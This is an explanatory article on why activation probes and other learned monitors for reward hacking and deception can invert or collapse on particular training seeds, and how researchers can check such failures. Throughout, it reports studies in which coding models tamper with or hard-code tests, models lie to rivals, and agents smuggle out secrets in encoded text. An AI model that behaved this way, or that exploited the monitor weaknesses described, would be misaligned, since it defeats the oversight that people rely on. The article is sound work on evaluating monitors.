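# Why a learned monitor can fail or invert on a single training seed, and how to diagnose it

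## Monitors, training seeds and what it means for a score to invert

Much of the final training of large language models is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader assigns a reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and here the word also means any trained model or agent whose behaviour somebody wants to monitor. Graders have flaws, and training tends to expose them. For example, a coding model that is rewarded whenever its tests pass can delete the test that exposes a bug instead of fixing the program. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how the grader computes it, rather than by doing the task.

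One defence is to train a second, much smaller system to flag such behaviour. A detector is any trained scorer meant to separate bad cases from good ones. A monitor is a detector applied to a policy's outputs or to its internal activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. Learned monitors often do well in testing but can still fail on a single training run. Suppose a research team trains the same policy five times, changing only the random seed. The monitor works on four of the runs, but on the fifth it gives honest answers higher suspicion scores than dishonest ones, or gives scores unrelated to honesty.

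### A probe on a coding model

Monitors that work on activations are usually probes, which are small classifiers, most often linear. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long vector of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant, so the score is *w·x + b*. To fit the probe, a researcher uses labelled examples to search for weights that give bad examples high scores and good ones low scores. Probes are attractive because they add little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the monitored model computes its activations anyway, so only the probe itself is extra. Their work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini to catch misuse.

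*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for reward hacking in Qwen3-8B, a small open language model. The model had at most three turns to solve each programming-contest problem, under a prompt that told it to make the tests pass by any means necessary. A stronger language model then examined the finished files and labelled each attempt for shortcuts, which were tampering with the tests, hard-coding the expected outputs, special-casing the visible inputs or bypassing the evaluation. The researchers took the average activation and the last token's activation from 22 layers of Qwen3-8B, once over everything the model wrote and once over the code alone, which gave 88 vectors per attempt. They fitted a linear classifier to each, put the 88 scores on a common scale and summed them into a single suspicion score. On problems outside the fitting data, an attempt with a shortcut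 outscored an attempt without one on the same problem about 97% of the time.

A monitor can also use text instead of activations. Jiang and colleagues also fitted classifiers to the text of the code, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares an activation probe with a prompted language model that rates each answer from 0 to 10. The prompted model is not fitted, so it has no training seed of its own. In that paper, both monitors give a yes-or-no decision, with a threshold chosen to flag about 5% of innocent validation cases.

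### What changes when the seed changes

A seed is the number that sets the starting point of the training software's random number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence of random numbers. In a typical run, the seed can affect the network's initial weights, the order of the training data and, in reinforcement learning, the rollouts, which are the attempts the policy makes during training. Rollouts are random because the software samples each token from a probability distribution.

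Differences between rollouts can compound, because each update depends on the rollouts just sampled and the next rollouts come from the updated policy. An early chance difference can therefore lead two runs to learn different habits. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained a coding policy three times with the same monitoring penalty, prompts, data order and settings. On one seed, 93% of the final answers passed the visible test but failed a hidden one, compared with 9% and 13% on the other two seeds.

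Ordinary test scores may not reveal a split like this. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that changing the initial weights and data order did not affect accuracy on inputs resembling the training data, but shifted accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, in the extreme case by more than 90%. People often want a monitor to work on such unfamiliar inputs.

Papers often use the word "seed" without specifying which of these things it changed, and the meaning varies between papers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed sets both the initial weights of the trained adapter (a small add-on to a fixed model) and the order of the data. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), it changed the initial weights and the dropout (randomly switching off units during training), but the code never passed it to the data loader, so all three runs saw the same batches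 in the same order. Zhou and Tao varied the policy's initialization and the sampling of rollouts but kept the data order fixed.

Fixing one source of randomness may remove little of the variation between training runs, because another source can produce nearly as much on its own. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the final loss across five training runs was 0.0082 when both initialization and data order varied, 0.0076 when only initialization varied and 0.0072 when only data order varied. Runs with the same seed can also differ, because when several graphics processors share the work, they can add numbers in varying order and round them differently. *The FID Lottery* (2026) isolates this effect by retraining 24 times with everything else held constant.

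A monitoring experiment has a further complication, since it involves two trained systems and a dataset, each with randomness of its own. Three terms keep them apart:

- The **policy seed** is the random seed of the run that trained the policy.
- The **detector seed** is the random seed of the run that trained the detector.
- The **sampling seed** decides which episodes (complete attempts at the task) the researchers collect, and how they split them into data for fitting and data for testing.

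Kramár and colleagues varied the detector seed while keeping the monitored Gemini model fixed. They trained each of their probes from 100 different initializations and kept the version that did best on validation data. A linear probe fitted by regularized logistic regression has a single best solution, so changing its seed should change almost nothing if the data stay the same. But a probe with hidden layers can reach different solutions from different seeds.

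It is harder to vary the policy seed without changing anything else. Zhou and Tao used the same frozen probe in all their runs, so any difference between those runs came from the policies and their rollouts. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) records training seeds and sampling seeds separately, which is good practice, but refits the probe on each policy in the main experiments. A difference between two policy seeds could then come from the policy or from the refitted probe.

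### AUROC, and what happens when the sign changes

The usual metric for a monitor is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (many papers shorten it to AUC). The curve plots detection rate against false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) equivalently defines AUROC as the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as one half. Here, positive cases are hacks and negative cases are honest attempts.

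In an invented example, three hacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest attempts score 0.6 and 0.2. These make six pairs of one hack and one honest attempt. The hack scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them all or adding ten to each would not change it.

AUROC is defined only when there is at least one case of each kind, so a policy seed that always hacks, or never does, has no AUROC. When Jiang and colleagues computed AUROC separately for each programming problem, 76 of their 315 test problems had no value because every attempt had the same label.

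Multiplying every score by −1 makes correctly ranked pairs wrong and wrongly ranked pairs correct, while ties stay ties. If *r* is the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, *w* the fraction ranked wrongly and *t* the fraction tied, then *r + w + t* = 1. The original AUROC is *a = r + t*/2, and the AUROC of the negated score is *w + t*/2, which equals 1 − *a*.

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.05 carries as much ranking information as one with 0.95, but it ranks examples in reverse, and changing the sign of its scores would correct this. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (Howard, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a perfect classifier with its labels swapped has an AUROC of zero. Changing the sign doesn't help at an AUROC of 0.5, because 1 − 0.5 is still 0.5.

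A monitor's score has inverted when its AUROC is reliably below 0.5, so that it ranks cases in the wrong order. A handful of test cases can produce an AUROC of 0.4 by luck. The score has collapsed when its AUROC is near 0.5, so that it carries no usable ranking. These failures need different explanations. An inverted score still depends on something related to the label, which the diagnosis has to identify. A collapsed score may no longer depend on anything related to the label, but hacks that cluster at both the very top and the very bottom of the scale can also give an AUROC of 0.5. Plotting the score distributions of hacks and non-hacks would show this clustering.

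Strong inversions occur in practice, and not only because of seeds. Jiang and colleagues fitted some of their detectors to successful hacks alone, then tested how well these ranked all attempted hacks, including failed ones. In the setting where the model could edit the tests, one detector scored 0.927 on successful hacks but 0.133 on attempts, because the two labels didn't match. Negating the score would have given 0.867 on attempts, which would look respectable to anyone who saw only that number.

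In use, a monitor whose score has collapsed flags honest and dishonest answers at about the same rate. If the score has inverted, the monitor flags mainly honest answers and gives hacks low suspicion scores, which is worse than having no monitor if people take a low score as reassurance.

### One backward run among five

Suppose a team trains a policy with five seeds and measures a monitor's AUROC on each. The numbers are invented:

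| Policy seed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.12 |

The mean is 0.79, the sample standard deviation 0.37 and the median 0.95. The mean alone suggests a mediocre monitor, although none of the five runs was mediocre, and the median alone suggests an excellent one. The median would be the same if the fifth run had scored 0.50 or 0.90, so it doesn't show whether that run inverted, collapsed or was only slightly weak.

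The standard deviation of 0.37 implies that at least one run scored below chance (0.5), because five values between 0.5 and 1 cannot have a sample standard deviation above about 0.27. But few readers will work this out, and most will take "0.79 ± 0.37" to mean that the monitor is noisy. Only the list of individual values shows that four runs rank well and one ranks backwards, so nobody can address the outlier without that list.

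### Why flipping the sign is no repair

Negating the scores on seed 5 would turn its 0.12 into 0.88, but knowing to do this requires labels that record whether that particular policy misbehaved. Without them, seed 5 produces high and low scores like any other seed, and the scores alone may not show which end indicates misbehavior. Negating the scores on every seed as a precaution would fix seed 5 but reduce the other four to between 0.03 and 0.06.

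A deployed monitor usually has no such labels, which is much of the reason for having a monitor. The problem may be manageable for coding, because hidden tests and a careful judge can label a sample of attempts from each new policy, although Jiang and colleagues needed individual judgments on 136,900 attempts to build their dataset. It is much worse for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest, and that apparent deception in natural settings is often at least as hard to label as the constructed kind. If they are right, nobody can routinely check whether a deception monitor's scores have inverted on a new policy.

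Flipping a monitor's score can also make it wrong where it was right. In one of Jayabahu's experiments, a language model was instructed to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe fitted to recover the true bit from conversations with allies was right on every held-out ally conversation, but had an AUROC of 0.080 on conversations with rivals. Negating its score would raise the AUROC on rival conversations to 0.920, but would make the probe wrong on every held-out ally conversation.

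If labelled cases from both situations are available, refitting the probe on all of them is a better option. When Jayabahu did this for policies trained by reward to deceive rivals, the new probe ranked the held-out rival conversations perfectly. In four such training set-ups, the cosine between the old and new probe directions at the final layer was 0.53 to 0.59, so the new probe was not the old one with its sign reversed, which would have given −1.

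## How much detectors vary from seed to seed

There seems to be no published example of the pattern in the invented table above, in which a monitor ranks well on most policy seeds and clearly backwards on one. An average could easily hide such a case, because few researchers retrain a policy several times and report an AUROC for each run. The published inversions affect every seed or are unrelated to seeds. A few detectors collapse on a single seed, and many barely change between seeds. Most of the stable results come from studies that never retrained the monitored model, so they only show how detectors vary with the detector seed or the sampling seed, not the policy seed.

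### Inversions that do not depend on the seed

The closest case, in Jayabahu's work on policies trained by reward to deceive rivals, shows that a probe can be wrong in the same way on all three seeds tested. The three policies were trained from Gemma-2-9B, an open model, with different seeds. At the final layer, a probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 ± 0.005 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. The policies told rivals the opposite of the truth, so a score that followed the policy's answer ranked the truth backwards regardless of seed.

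Jiang and colleagues found an inversion confined to one kind of hack. When the coding model emptied the test file, two of their detectors usually ranked the attempt below honest failures, with AUROCs of 0.16 and 0.20, while a third reached 0.80. The researchers explain that the first two detectors were following their training labels.

Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, report two more detectors that score backwards. They study language-model agents that an attacker has tricked into smuggling out secrets in encoded form, such as Base64 or the first letters of a poem's lines. A text classifier that they fine-tuned for comparison scored 0.295 on kinds of encoding absent from its training data, which is well below chance, though they call it a collapse. Their own activation probe also scores backwards at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.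 Attacks average 0.11 there, and harmless requests average 0.62. They reverse the sign at that position and get an AUROC of 0.913, so the unreversed AUROC would be 0.087. They knew about this reversal from labelled examples and built it into the monitor.

### A collapse on one detector seed

The clearest published case of a detector collapsing comes from image classification. In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan (2026) trained a detector to predict when an image classifier was wrong. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Its weights stayed fixed throughout.

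The detector takes activations from five points in the network. At each point it computes three groups of features: the frequency content of the activations, their energy at several scales (from a wavelet transform), and simple statistics such as the mean and variance. This gives 112 numbers per point. A small recurrent network processes the five points forwards and backwards, and outputs the probability that the classifier is wrong. Training has four stages of ten epochs (passes through the data) each. The first stage uses the classifier's natural errors, the second uses rotated, shifted and noisy images, the third uses images altered to fool the classifier, and the fourth uses a mixture.

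On three seeds, the detector had AUROCs of 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962 (mean 0.790, standard deviation 0.253). Only the detector seed changed between runs; the classifier stayed the same. Arunan attributes the failure to initialization, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the initial weights from that of other things a seed can affect, such as batch order and dropout.

The failed detector probably gave every image the same score, though Arunan doesn't report its scores. Identical scores tie every pair, which makes the AUROC exactly 0.500, the value reported. A random ranking of several hundred errors against several thousand correct answers would typically miss 0.500 by about 0.01. Early stopping may have contributed to the failure. Training halts when the validation AUROC stops improving for five epochs (ten, in another passage), so a detector that starts badly might never get past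 the first stage.

Arunan then ran the ablations on seed 42 alone, retraining the detector with one component removed or changed. The unmodified detector had scored 0.909 on this seed. Removing the frequency features raised the AUROC to 0.958, while removing the wavelet features lowered it to 0.871 and removing the statistics lowered it to 0.883. Two architecture changes each gave 0.880. All of these effects are smaller than the 0.053 difference between the unmodified detector's two working seeds, so the ablations can't support the paper's conclusion that the wavelet and statistical features contribute consistently. Arunan also takes a preliminary result of 0.519 on the smaller ResNet-18 as a sign that the method needs a deep network, but the paper doesn't report the number of seeds, so this could equally be another failed run.

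Two other problems call for caution about this paper. First, its training and test errors both come from the CIFAR-10 validation set, and Arunan doesn't describe a split between them, so memorization may inflate the good scores. Second, one comparison method, the Mahalanobis distance, is inverted. It measures how far an activation lies from the training data relative to the data's spread, and it scored 0.327. If negated, it would score 0.673, well above the next best comparison method's 0.557. Arunan describes the comparison methods as hovering around 0.50 to 0.55 and gives no per-seed figures for them.

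### Encoders that collapsed under one seed

A collapse can also start in the monitored model. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested detectors meant to flag materials unlike those in a model's training data. The monitored models were graph neural networks, which represent a material as atoms joined by bonds and predict properties such as stiffness. The detectors used the networks' embeddings, the vectors just before the final prediction. Yu and colleagues trained the networks from three seeds (42, 123 and 456) and kept the embeddings fixed while testing the detectors.

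With seed 42, seven of the networks produced the same embedding for every material. All seven had the same architecture and predicted the same property, the frequency of vibrations in a crystal. They trained normally with the other two seeds. A detector that sees only a constant embedding has to give every material the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 however good the detector is. (Seed 42 is also the number of Arunan's good seed. A seed's number means nothing outside the program that uses it.)

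Yu and colleagues disclosed the problem and averaged over the two remaining seeds for the affected settings. That is reasonable in a benchmark for comparing detectors, because no detector could have worked on those embeddings. The averages are less useful for estimating how often monitoring a new network will fail, because they leave out those failures.

The detectors in the benchmark were poor nearly everywhere, so it doesn't show a good monitor failing on one seed. The best of the 15 had a mean AUROC of 0.531. The means varied little between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.003 or less, but each is an average over 264 combinations of task, architecture and type of unfamiliar material. If a detector's AUROC fell from 1.0 to 0.5 in one combination, its mean would drop by only 0.002.

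### Eight policies in CoinRun

In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020), Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues retrained a reinforcement learning policy many times and measured a monitor on each successful run. Their policies played CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. At every step, the policy assigns a probability to each action. The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*, is low when one action has most of the probability and high when the probabilities are nearly equal. Sedlmeier and colleagues expected training to reduce entropy on familiar levels, so that high entropy would signal an unfamiliar one.

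The researchers repeated the experiment 40 times, each time training on four new levels. They kept only the 8 policies that reached the maximum return of 10. For each of these, they tested the entropy score on about 20,000 game states, half from the training levels and half from levels the policy had not trained on. They did this for two saved copies of the policy, one from after the first training update and one from the end of training.

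| Detector | Median AUROC | Range over eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy after the first update | 0.74 | 0.706–0.784 |
| Entropy at the end of training | 0.63 | 0.516–0.761 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 | not stated |
| SO-GAAL | 0.69 | not stated |
| MO-GAAL | 0.65 | not stated |

The last three are general-purpose anomaly detectors that Sedlmeier and colleagues fitted on states from the training levels. The entropy score has no fitted weights, so its spread cannot come from the detector seed. It could come from the policy, the levels or the sampled states, which all changed together.

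No run inverted, though the AUROC for the worst final policy was close to chance. All eight final policies had perfect returns, so the return couldn't be used to predict which ones the score would work on. The AUROC range was about three times as wide at the end of training as after the first update. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general visual features and later concentrates on those that matter for winning. This is hard to reconcile with their original idea, since after a single update the policy has had little chance to become more decisive on familiar levels. The score may be detecting something else. The 32 discarded policies have no AUROC, so the spread across all training runs could be larger.

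*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark for the same kind of detection, doesn't repeat this design. One seed sets the environment, the data collection and the detector's initial weights, and the release includes only one trained policy. The results can therefore be used to rank detectors on that policy, but not to tell how the ranking would change on another.

### Stable results with the monitored model held fixed

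Revankar and colleagues checked their probe on three seeds and found very little variation. They fitted a logistic regression to eight kinds of encoding, tested it on a ninth, and averaged the AUROC over all nine choices of held-out kind. On Mistral-7B, the least stable of the three models in their table, the three seeds gave averages of 0.9805, 0.9785 and 0.9675. Their headline figure of 0.006 is a standard deviation across seeds, and the range on Mistral-7B is 0.013. The probes from different seeds also pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998.

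They conclude that the result comes from the encoding task and not from a particular training seed. That is true only of the probe's seed. The researchers never retrained the language models, so the check doesn't show what would happen with a Mistral-7B from a different training run. The scores behind the averages are also uneven. With seed 42, the Mistral-7B probe scored only 0.762 on secrets hidden in a paraphrased story, although its average was 0.98.

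A logistic regression probe is almost certain to be stable across detector seeds, because logistic regression has a single best solution. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measures how much a researcher can gain by reporting the best of many seeds instead of the mean. Over 1,965 datasets, reporting the best of 100 seeds gained nothing for logistic regression and 0.026 AUROC for random forests, which make random choices while fitting.

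The 100-seed sweep by Kramár and colleagues is more informative, because most of their probes have hidden layers. On public classification datasets, with activations from Gemma-2 9B, the best seed beat the median seed by 0.011 AUROC on average. The choice of architecture made about ten times as much difference. At the median seed, the best architecture scored 0.933 and the linear probe 0.824.

The tenfold ratio is probably too high. Kramár and colleagues trained the linear probe with settings tuned for much larger probes and suspect that this hurt its performance, since a logistic regression from earlier work did far better on the same datasets. Probes found by an automated search beat that regression by about 0.031 on average, which is about three times the gain from choosing a seed.

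A bigger limitation for diagnosing outliers is that the gap between the best seed and the median doesn't show how bad the worst seed was. If one of the 100 probes had scored 0.2, neither the best score nor the median would have changed noticeably. On Gemini, where Kramár and colleagues measured a weighted error rate instead of AUROC, some architectures varied a great deal between seeds. One probe had an error of 0.076 at its median seed, 0.045 at the seed that did best on validation data and 0.022 at the seed with the lowest error. Neither Gemini nor Gemma changed between runs.

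A detector's AUROC can also stay steady across seeds while the share of true cases it catches at a fixed threshold varies. *Adsorbate-Free Screening of Dissociative Water Adsorption on Nickel Nanoparticles* (2026), a chemistry paper, describes a classifier trained with five seeds on the same data split. Its AUROC was 0.970 ± 0.009, but at the fixed threshold the researchers planned to use, the share of true cases it caught was 0.710 ± 0.062, and one seed caught only 0.602. A monitor that raises an alarm at a fixed threshold could vary in the same way.

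### When the seed changes the data

In some probe papers, changing the seed also changes how the data is split. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), each of the five or ten seeds splits the data differently into fitting and test sets. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026), each of the five seeds changes both the monitor's training and the splits. The researchers did this so that their results would not depend on one small test set. It makes the average more trustworthy, but if one seed fails, a reader can't tell whether the monitor trained badly or the test set was unusual.

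The split alone can matter a lot. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) tests a system that spots defects in photographs of objects and that a person can correct without retraining. Across 20 splits, the change in AUROC from these corrections ranged from −0.03 to +0.31 for toothbrushes. A single split could also reverse which of two ways of choosing images for correction performed better.

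### Retraining the monitored model

Only a few of the stable results come from retraining the model that the detector monitors. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) is the most relevant. It uses neural networks to imitate physical systems such as bouncing balls, and a score is meant to predict where they will be wrong. The researchers retrained each network from scratch with three seeds and recomputed the AUROC for 54 combinations of system and test condition. The median standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.04, and the largest spread was 0.06. In some conditions the score ranked errors poorly, but it did so on every seed, and no single seed reversed a conclusion.

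*Nanopath* (2026) isolates the effect of the monitored model's seed even more cleanly, by retraining an image model for pathology slides with three seeds while keeping the data splits and the probes' randomness fixed. The overall score ranged from 0.616 to 0.620 for the main training recipe and varied even less for a second recipe. However, the score combines several tasks, so changes on some tasks could partly offset a large change on another.

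Neither study used reinforcement learning, where early differences between runs can compound, so the studies are weak evidence that a monitor would be equally stable across policies trained that way.

Some studies train several policies by reinforcement learning but combine the results before computing an AUROC. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) trained 100 policies, half of them on private documents they were not supposed to use, and tested whether an audit could tell the two halves apart. Each policy received one score, and the AUROC of 0.756 was computed across policies, so no single policy has an AUROC that could be inverted.

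*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* pooled answers from the original model and from three policy seeds that had learned to hack, then fitted probes on 80% of the answers and tested them on the rest. The fitting data included every seed, so the probes could adapt to all three policies and were never tested on an unseen one. The pooled AUROC also compares hacks from one policy with honest answers from another. It could therefore stay high even if a probe scored one policy's honest answers above its hacks, as long as the probe got the other comparisons right.

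## Checking that the inversion is real

When a monitor ranks cases well on four policy seeds and backwards on a fifth, the fifth policy may be unusual. Swapped labels or a small, unrepresentative test sample could produce the same results, and ruling them out requires no retraining, so these checks come first. A sensible order is to check how the labels are coded, whether higher scores are supposed to indicate positive cases, how many cases of each kind there are, and which token the probe reads, and then to recompute the AUROC with separate code.

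### Labels and score direction

The researcher should read ten or twenty attempts from the outlying seed next to their labels to check that the labels are right. Swapping the two labels has the same effect on AUROC as negating the scores. In the invented table above, a swap would mean the fifth seed's true value is 0.88, which is still below all the others, so a swap is possible but wouldn't explain the whole difference. Attaching labels to the wrong attempts, for instance because two files list them in different orders, usually gives a value near 0.5 and looks like a collapse.

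Software can also swap the classes. The Python library scikit-learn sorts class names alphabetically, so with the labels "hack" and "honest", its second column contains the probability of "honest". Code that uses this column as a suspicion score will rank everything backwards. This mistake would affect every seed run through the same code, but it could affect only one if someone processed that seed separately.

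The choice of negative cases can also change a detector's AUROC. Zhou and Tao's coding policies produced honest solutions, hacks and attempts that failed even the visible test. On two of the seeds described earlier, 72 of 128 attempts failed this way. A detector might rank hacks above honest solutions but below these failed attempts, in which case counting the failures as negatives would lower its AUROC.

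The next check is whether a higher score means higher risk. Some useful quantities fall as risk rises, such as the probability a model assigns to its own words. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) compares a probe with three measures of a model's uncertainty, and reverses the sign of the log-probability so that a larger value always means a greater estimated risk. Other scores have no natural direction. The first principal component of a set of activations is the line along which they vary most, and software can return either end of that line as positive. A team using it as a monitor has to set the sign consistently on every run, or some seeds will invert by accident.

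Negating the scores and recomputing the AUROC is a common check, but it tests the AUROC calculation, not whether the original scores pointed the right way. *Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun* (2026), a study of a cryptocurrency platform, acknowledges this limitation. It reports an AUROC of 0.536 for its model's negated scores, which implies 0.464 for the originals.

A more informative test is to run cases with known answers through the code that scored the outlying seed. A frozen probe should still correctly rank the data it was fitted on. If it ranks that data backwards, the scoring code is wrong.

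### How many cases of each kind

The noise in a measured AUROC depends heavily on how many hacks and how many honest attempts are in the data. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which uses probes to find mistaken tool calls, describes AUROC as "invariant to class imbalance", but this is true only of the value AUROC approaches as the data grow. Making hacks rarer doesn't change that value because it doesn't change how they rank against honest attempts.

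Suppose there are *n₁* hacks and *n₀* honest attempts, and so *n₁n₀* pairs. AUROC is the number of correctly ranked pairs, known as the Mann–Whitney *U*, divided by *n₁n₀*. If the scores have nothing to do with the labels, every ordering of hacks among honest attempts is equally likely, and *U* has a variance of *n₁n₀*(*n₁* + *n₀* + 1)/12. Dividing by (*n₁n₀*)² and taking the square root gives the standard error of AUROC under chance:

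SE = √[(*n₁* + *n₀* + 1) / (12 *n₁n₀*)]

The formula assumes independent cases and no ties. With 10 hacks and 10 honest attempts, it gives a standard error of 0.13, so an AUROC of 0.30 is only 1.5 standard errors below chance. An uninformative score would have an AUROC of 0.30 or lower about 7% of the time. Across five seeds with uninformative scores, there is about a 30% chance that at least one would fall that low. With 75 of each, the standard error is 0.047, and an AUROC of 0.30 is more than four standard errors below chance.

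When one class is much larger than the other, the AUROC's standard error is roughly 0.29 divided by the square root of the smaller class's count. Ten hacks and 1,000 honest attempts give 0.09, not much better than the 0.13 from ten of each. If a policy rarely misbehaves, the AUROC is therefore noisy however many honest attempts the researchers collect. The same problem arises if a policy almost always misbehaves, because honest attempts are then the smaller class.

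Both problems appear in the three runs that Zhou and Tao trained with the same monitoring penalty. They report shares of 128 attempts, which convert to these counts:

| Policy seed | Hacks | Honest solutions | Standard error at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 1 | 0.291 |
| 1 | 17 | 39 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 12 | 44 | 0.095 |

The remaining attempts failed the visible test. On seed 0, a monitor's AUROC would be the share of the 119 hacks that scored above the one honest solution, and that share could be almost any value between 0 and 1. On seed 2, an AUROC of 0.35 would be only 1.6 standard errors below chance.

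If the team has saved the policy, it can sample more attempts. At seed 2's rate, collecting 75 hacks would take about 800 attempts. Prompting the policy to cheat would be quicker, but prompted hacks may differ from unprompted ones.

Jayabahu required at least 25 cases in the smaller class before calculating certain AUROCs. That takes about 500 cases in total if the smaller class makes up 5% of them, and 2,500 if it makes up 1%. Without the rule, one estimate would have rested on five cases. Jayabahu describes the rule as a screen, not a guarantee of precision, and 25 is a low minimum. With 25 cases in each class, an AUROC has to fall below about 0.34 to be two standard errors below chance.

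Far more data is needed to show that an AUROC just below 0.5 is a real inversion. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tests whether a probe can predict when an inserted error will spoil a model's final answer. It defines any AUROC below 0.5 as inverted, but describes values from 0.47 to 0.53 on five models as at or near chance. The latter description is safer, because 0.47 would be two standard errors below chance only with about 740 cases where the error spoiled the answer and 740 where it didn't.

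### Cases that resemble one another

The formula treats every case as independent, but ten attempts at the same programming problem may succeed or fail together. Zhou and Tao allowed for this when they tested their monitors on 128 hacks and 128 honest solutions. They resampled the problems with replacement 1,000 times, keeping all attempts at each problem together. The resulting 95% interval for a prompted language model with an AUROC of 0.505 was about ±0.09. The formula gives ±0.07, so the 256 attempts gave about as much information as 170 independent ones.

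Dependence between cases can be strong enough to make the formula useless. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) reports a forecasting model for financial returns that had an AUROC of 0.137 in one of five test periods. The paper does not estimate how many standard errors this is below chance, because one event can supply up to ten correlated positive cases and returns on the same day tend to move together. It reports only that 0.137 is far below the range of the other four periods, 0.483 to 0.868.

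A p-value would require a blocked permutation test, which shuffles the labels many times in blocks that keep related cases together and counts how often the AUROC on shuffled labels is as low as the real one. For a monitor that scores every step of an agent's work, a block could be one episode.

Even a carefully computed confidence interval may leave out the randomness that matters most. One of Jayabahu's probes, fitted to detect an instruction to deceive, had an AUROC of 0.965 (interval 0.948 to 0.978), but two further runs with more episodes gave 0.849 and 0.897. The interval came from resampling the test episodes with the probe fixed, whereas each run collected new episodes and fitted a new probe.

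### Three readings from one Qwen model

Jayabahu also reports three AUROCs that look very much like one inverted seed and two collapsed ones. A system prompt told Qwen-7B, an open model, to lie to rivals about the secret bit. A probe fitted on conversations with allies predicted the true bit in conversations with rivals with AUROCs of 0.205, 0.479 and 0.531.

Each run had about 150 rival conversations for testing. Jayabahu did not keep the exact class counts, but the game draws the two values of the bit about equally often, so 75 of each is a reasonable assumption. The standard error is then 0.047. The first AUROC is about six standard errors below chance, and the other two are within one standard error of chance. Even with 30 of one value and 120 of the other, the first AUROC would still be five standard errors below chance.

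Repeated prompts are a bigger worry. Jayabahu warns that the same prompt configuration can recur, and the probe reads the model's activations before the model writes anything, so identical prompts give identical activations. If many of the 150 conversations were duplicates, six standard errors would overstate the evidence by an unknown amount.

The inversion at 0.205 is probably real for that probe and those conversations, but it isn't evidence about policy seeds, because Jayabahu prompted this model without retraining it and all three runs used the same weights. The paper doesn't specify what the seed changed in these runs. The most likely candidate is the sampling seed, but confirming that would take an experiment that changes one seed at a time.

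Jayabahu concludes that researchers should not characterize a set-up by a single below-chance AUROC when its seeds fall on both sides of chance. Before blaming an outlier on the policy, researchers should also confirm that the runs used different policies, for example by comparing checksums of the weight files.

### The token the probe reads

A probe fitted on activations at one token may give meaningless scores at another. Zhou and Tao's probe had an AUROC of 0.775 when read at the end of the policy's code. During training, however, their software appended a short exchange in which the policy said it had answered truthfully, and read the probe at the last token of that exchange. The score stayed around 10⁻⁹ on all three seeds, from the first recorded step to the last, although at least 95% of the final attempts were hacks. A score that stays near zero on every seed suggests a measurement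 fault rather than an unusual policy.

Scores this small can still rank cases correctly, and AUROC depends only on their order. But rounding can destroy the ranking. In 16-bit half precision, 10⁻⁹ rounds to zero, which would tie all the cases. Computing AUROC from the raw sum *w·x + b*, before the software turns it into a probability, reduces this risk.

A shift of two tokens can change the result. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B that Jayabahu trained by reward, the truth probe had an AUROC of 0.000 at the last token of the prompt but did not invert at the third token from the end. Counting back from the end is also unreliable across models, because the markers that open the model's turn take up several tokens in Llama and fewer in Gemma.

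A position error could affect a single seed if the code always reads the last token and one policy's answers end differently, perhaps because they hit the length limit. Printing the token the probe read for a few attempts on a normal seed and a few on the outlier would reveal this.

### An inversion that survived the checks

*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) shows how to rule out a sign error. One detector in the paper adds faint noise to an image and uses DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, to measure how similar the noisy copy is to the original. The method is based on the assumption that noise changes real photographs less than generated images. The paper tests it on 800 real photographs and 100 images from each of seven generators. At a noise level of 0.05, the AUROC was between 0.587 and 0.931 for five generators, but 0.408 for Stable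 Diffusion 1.5 and 0.445 for Wukong, a related generator.

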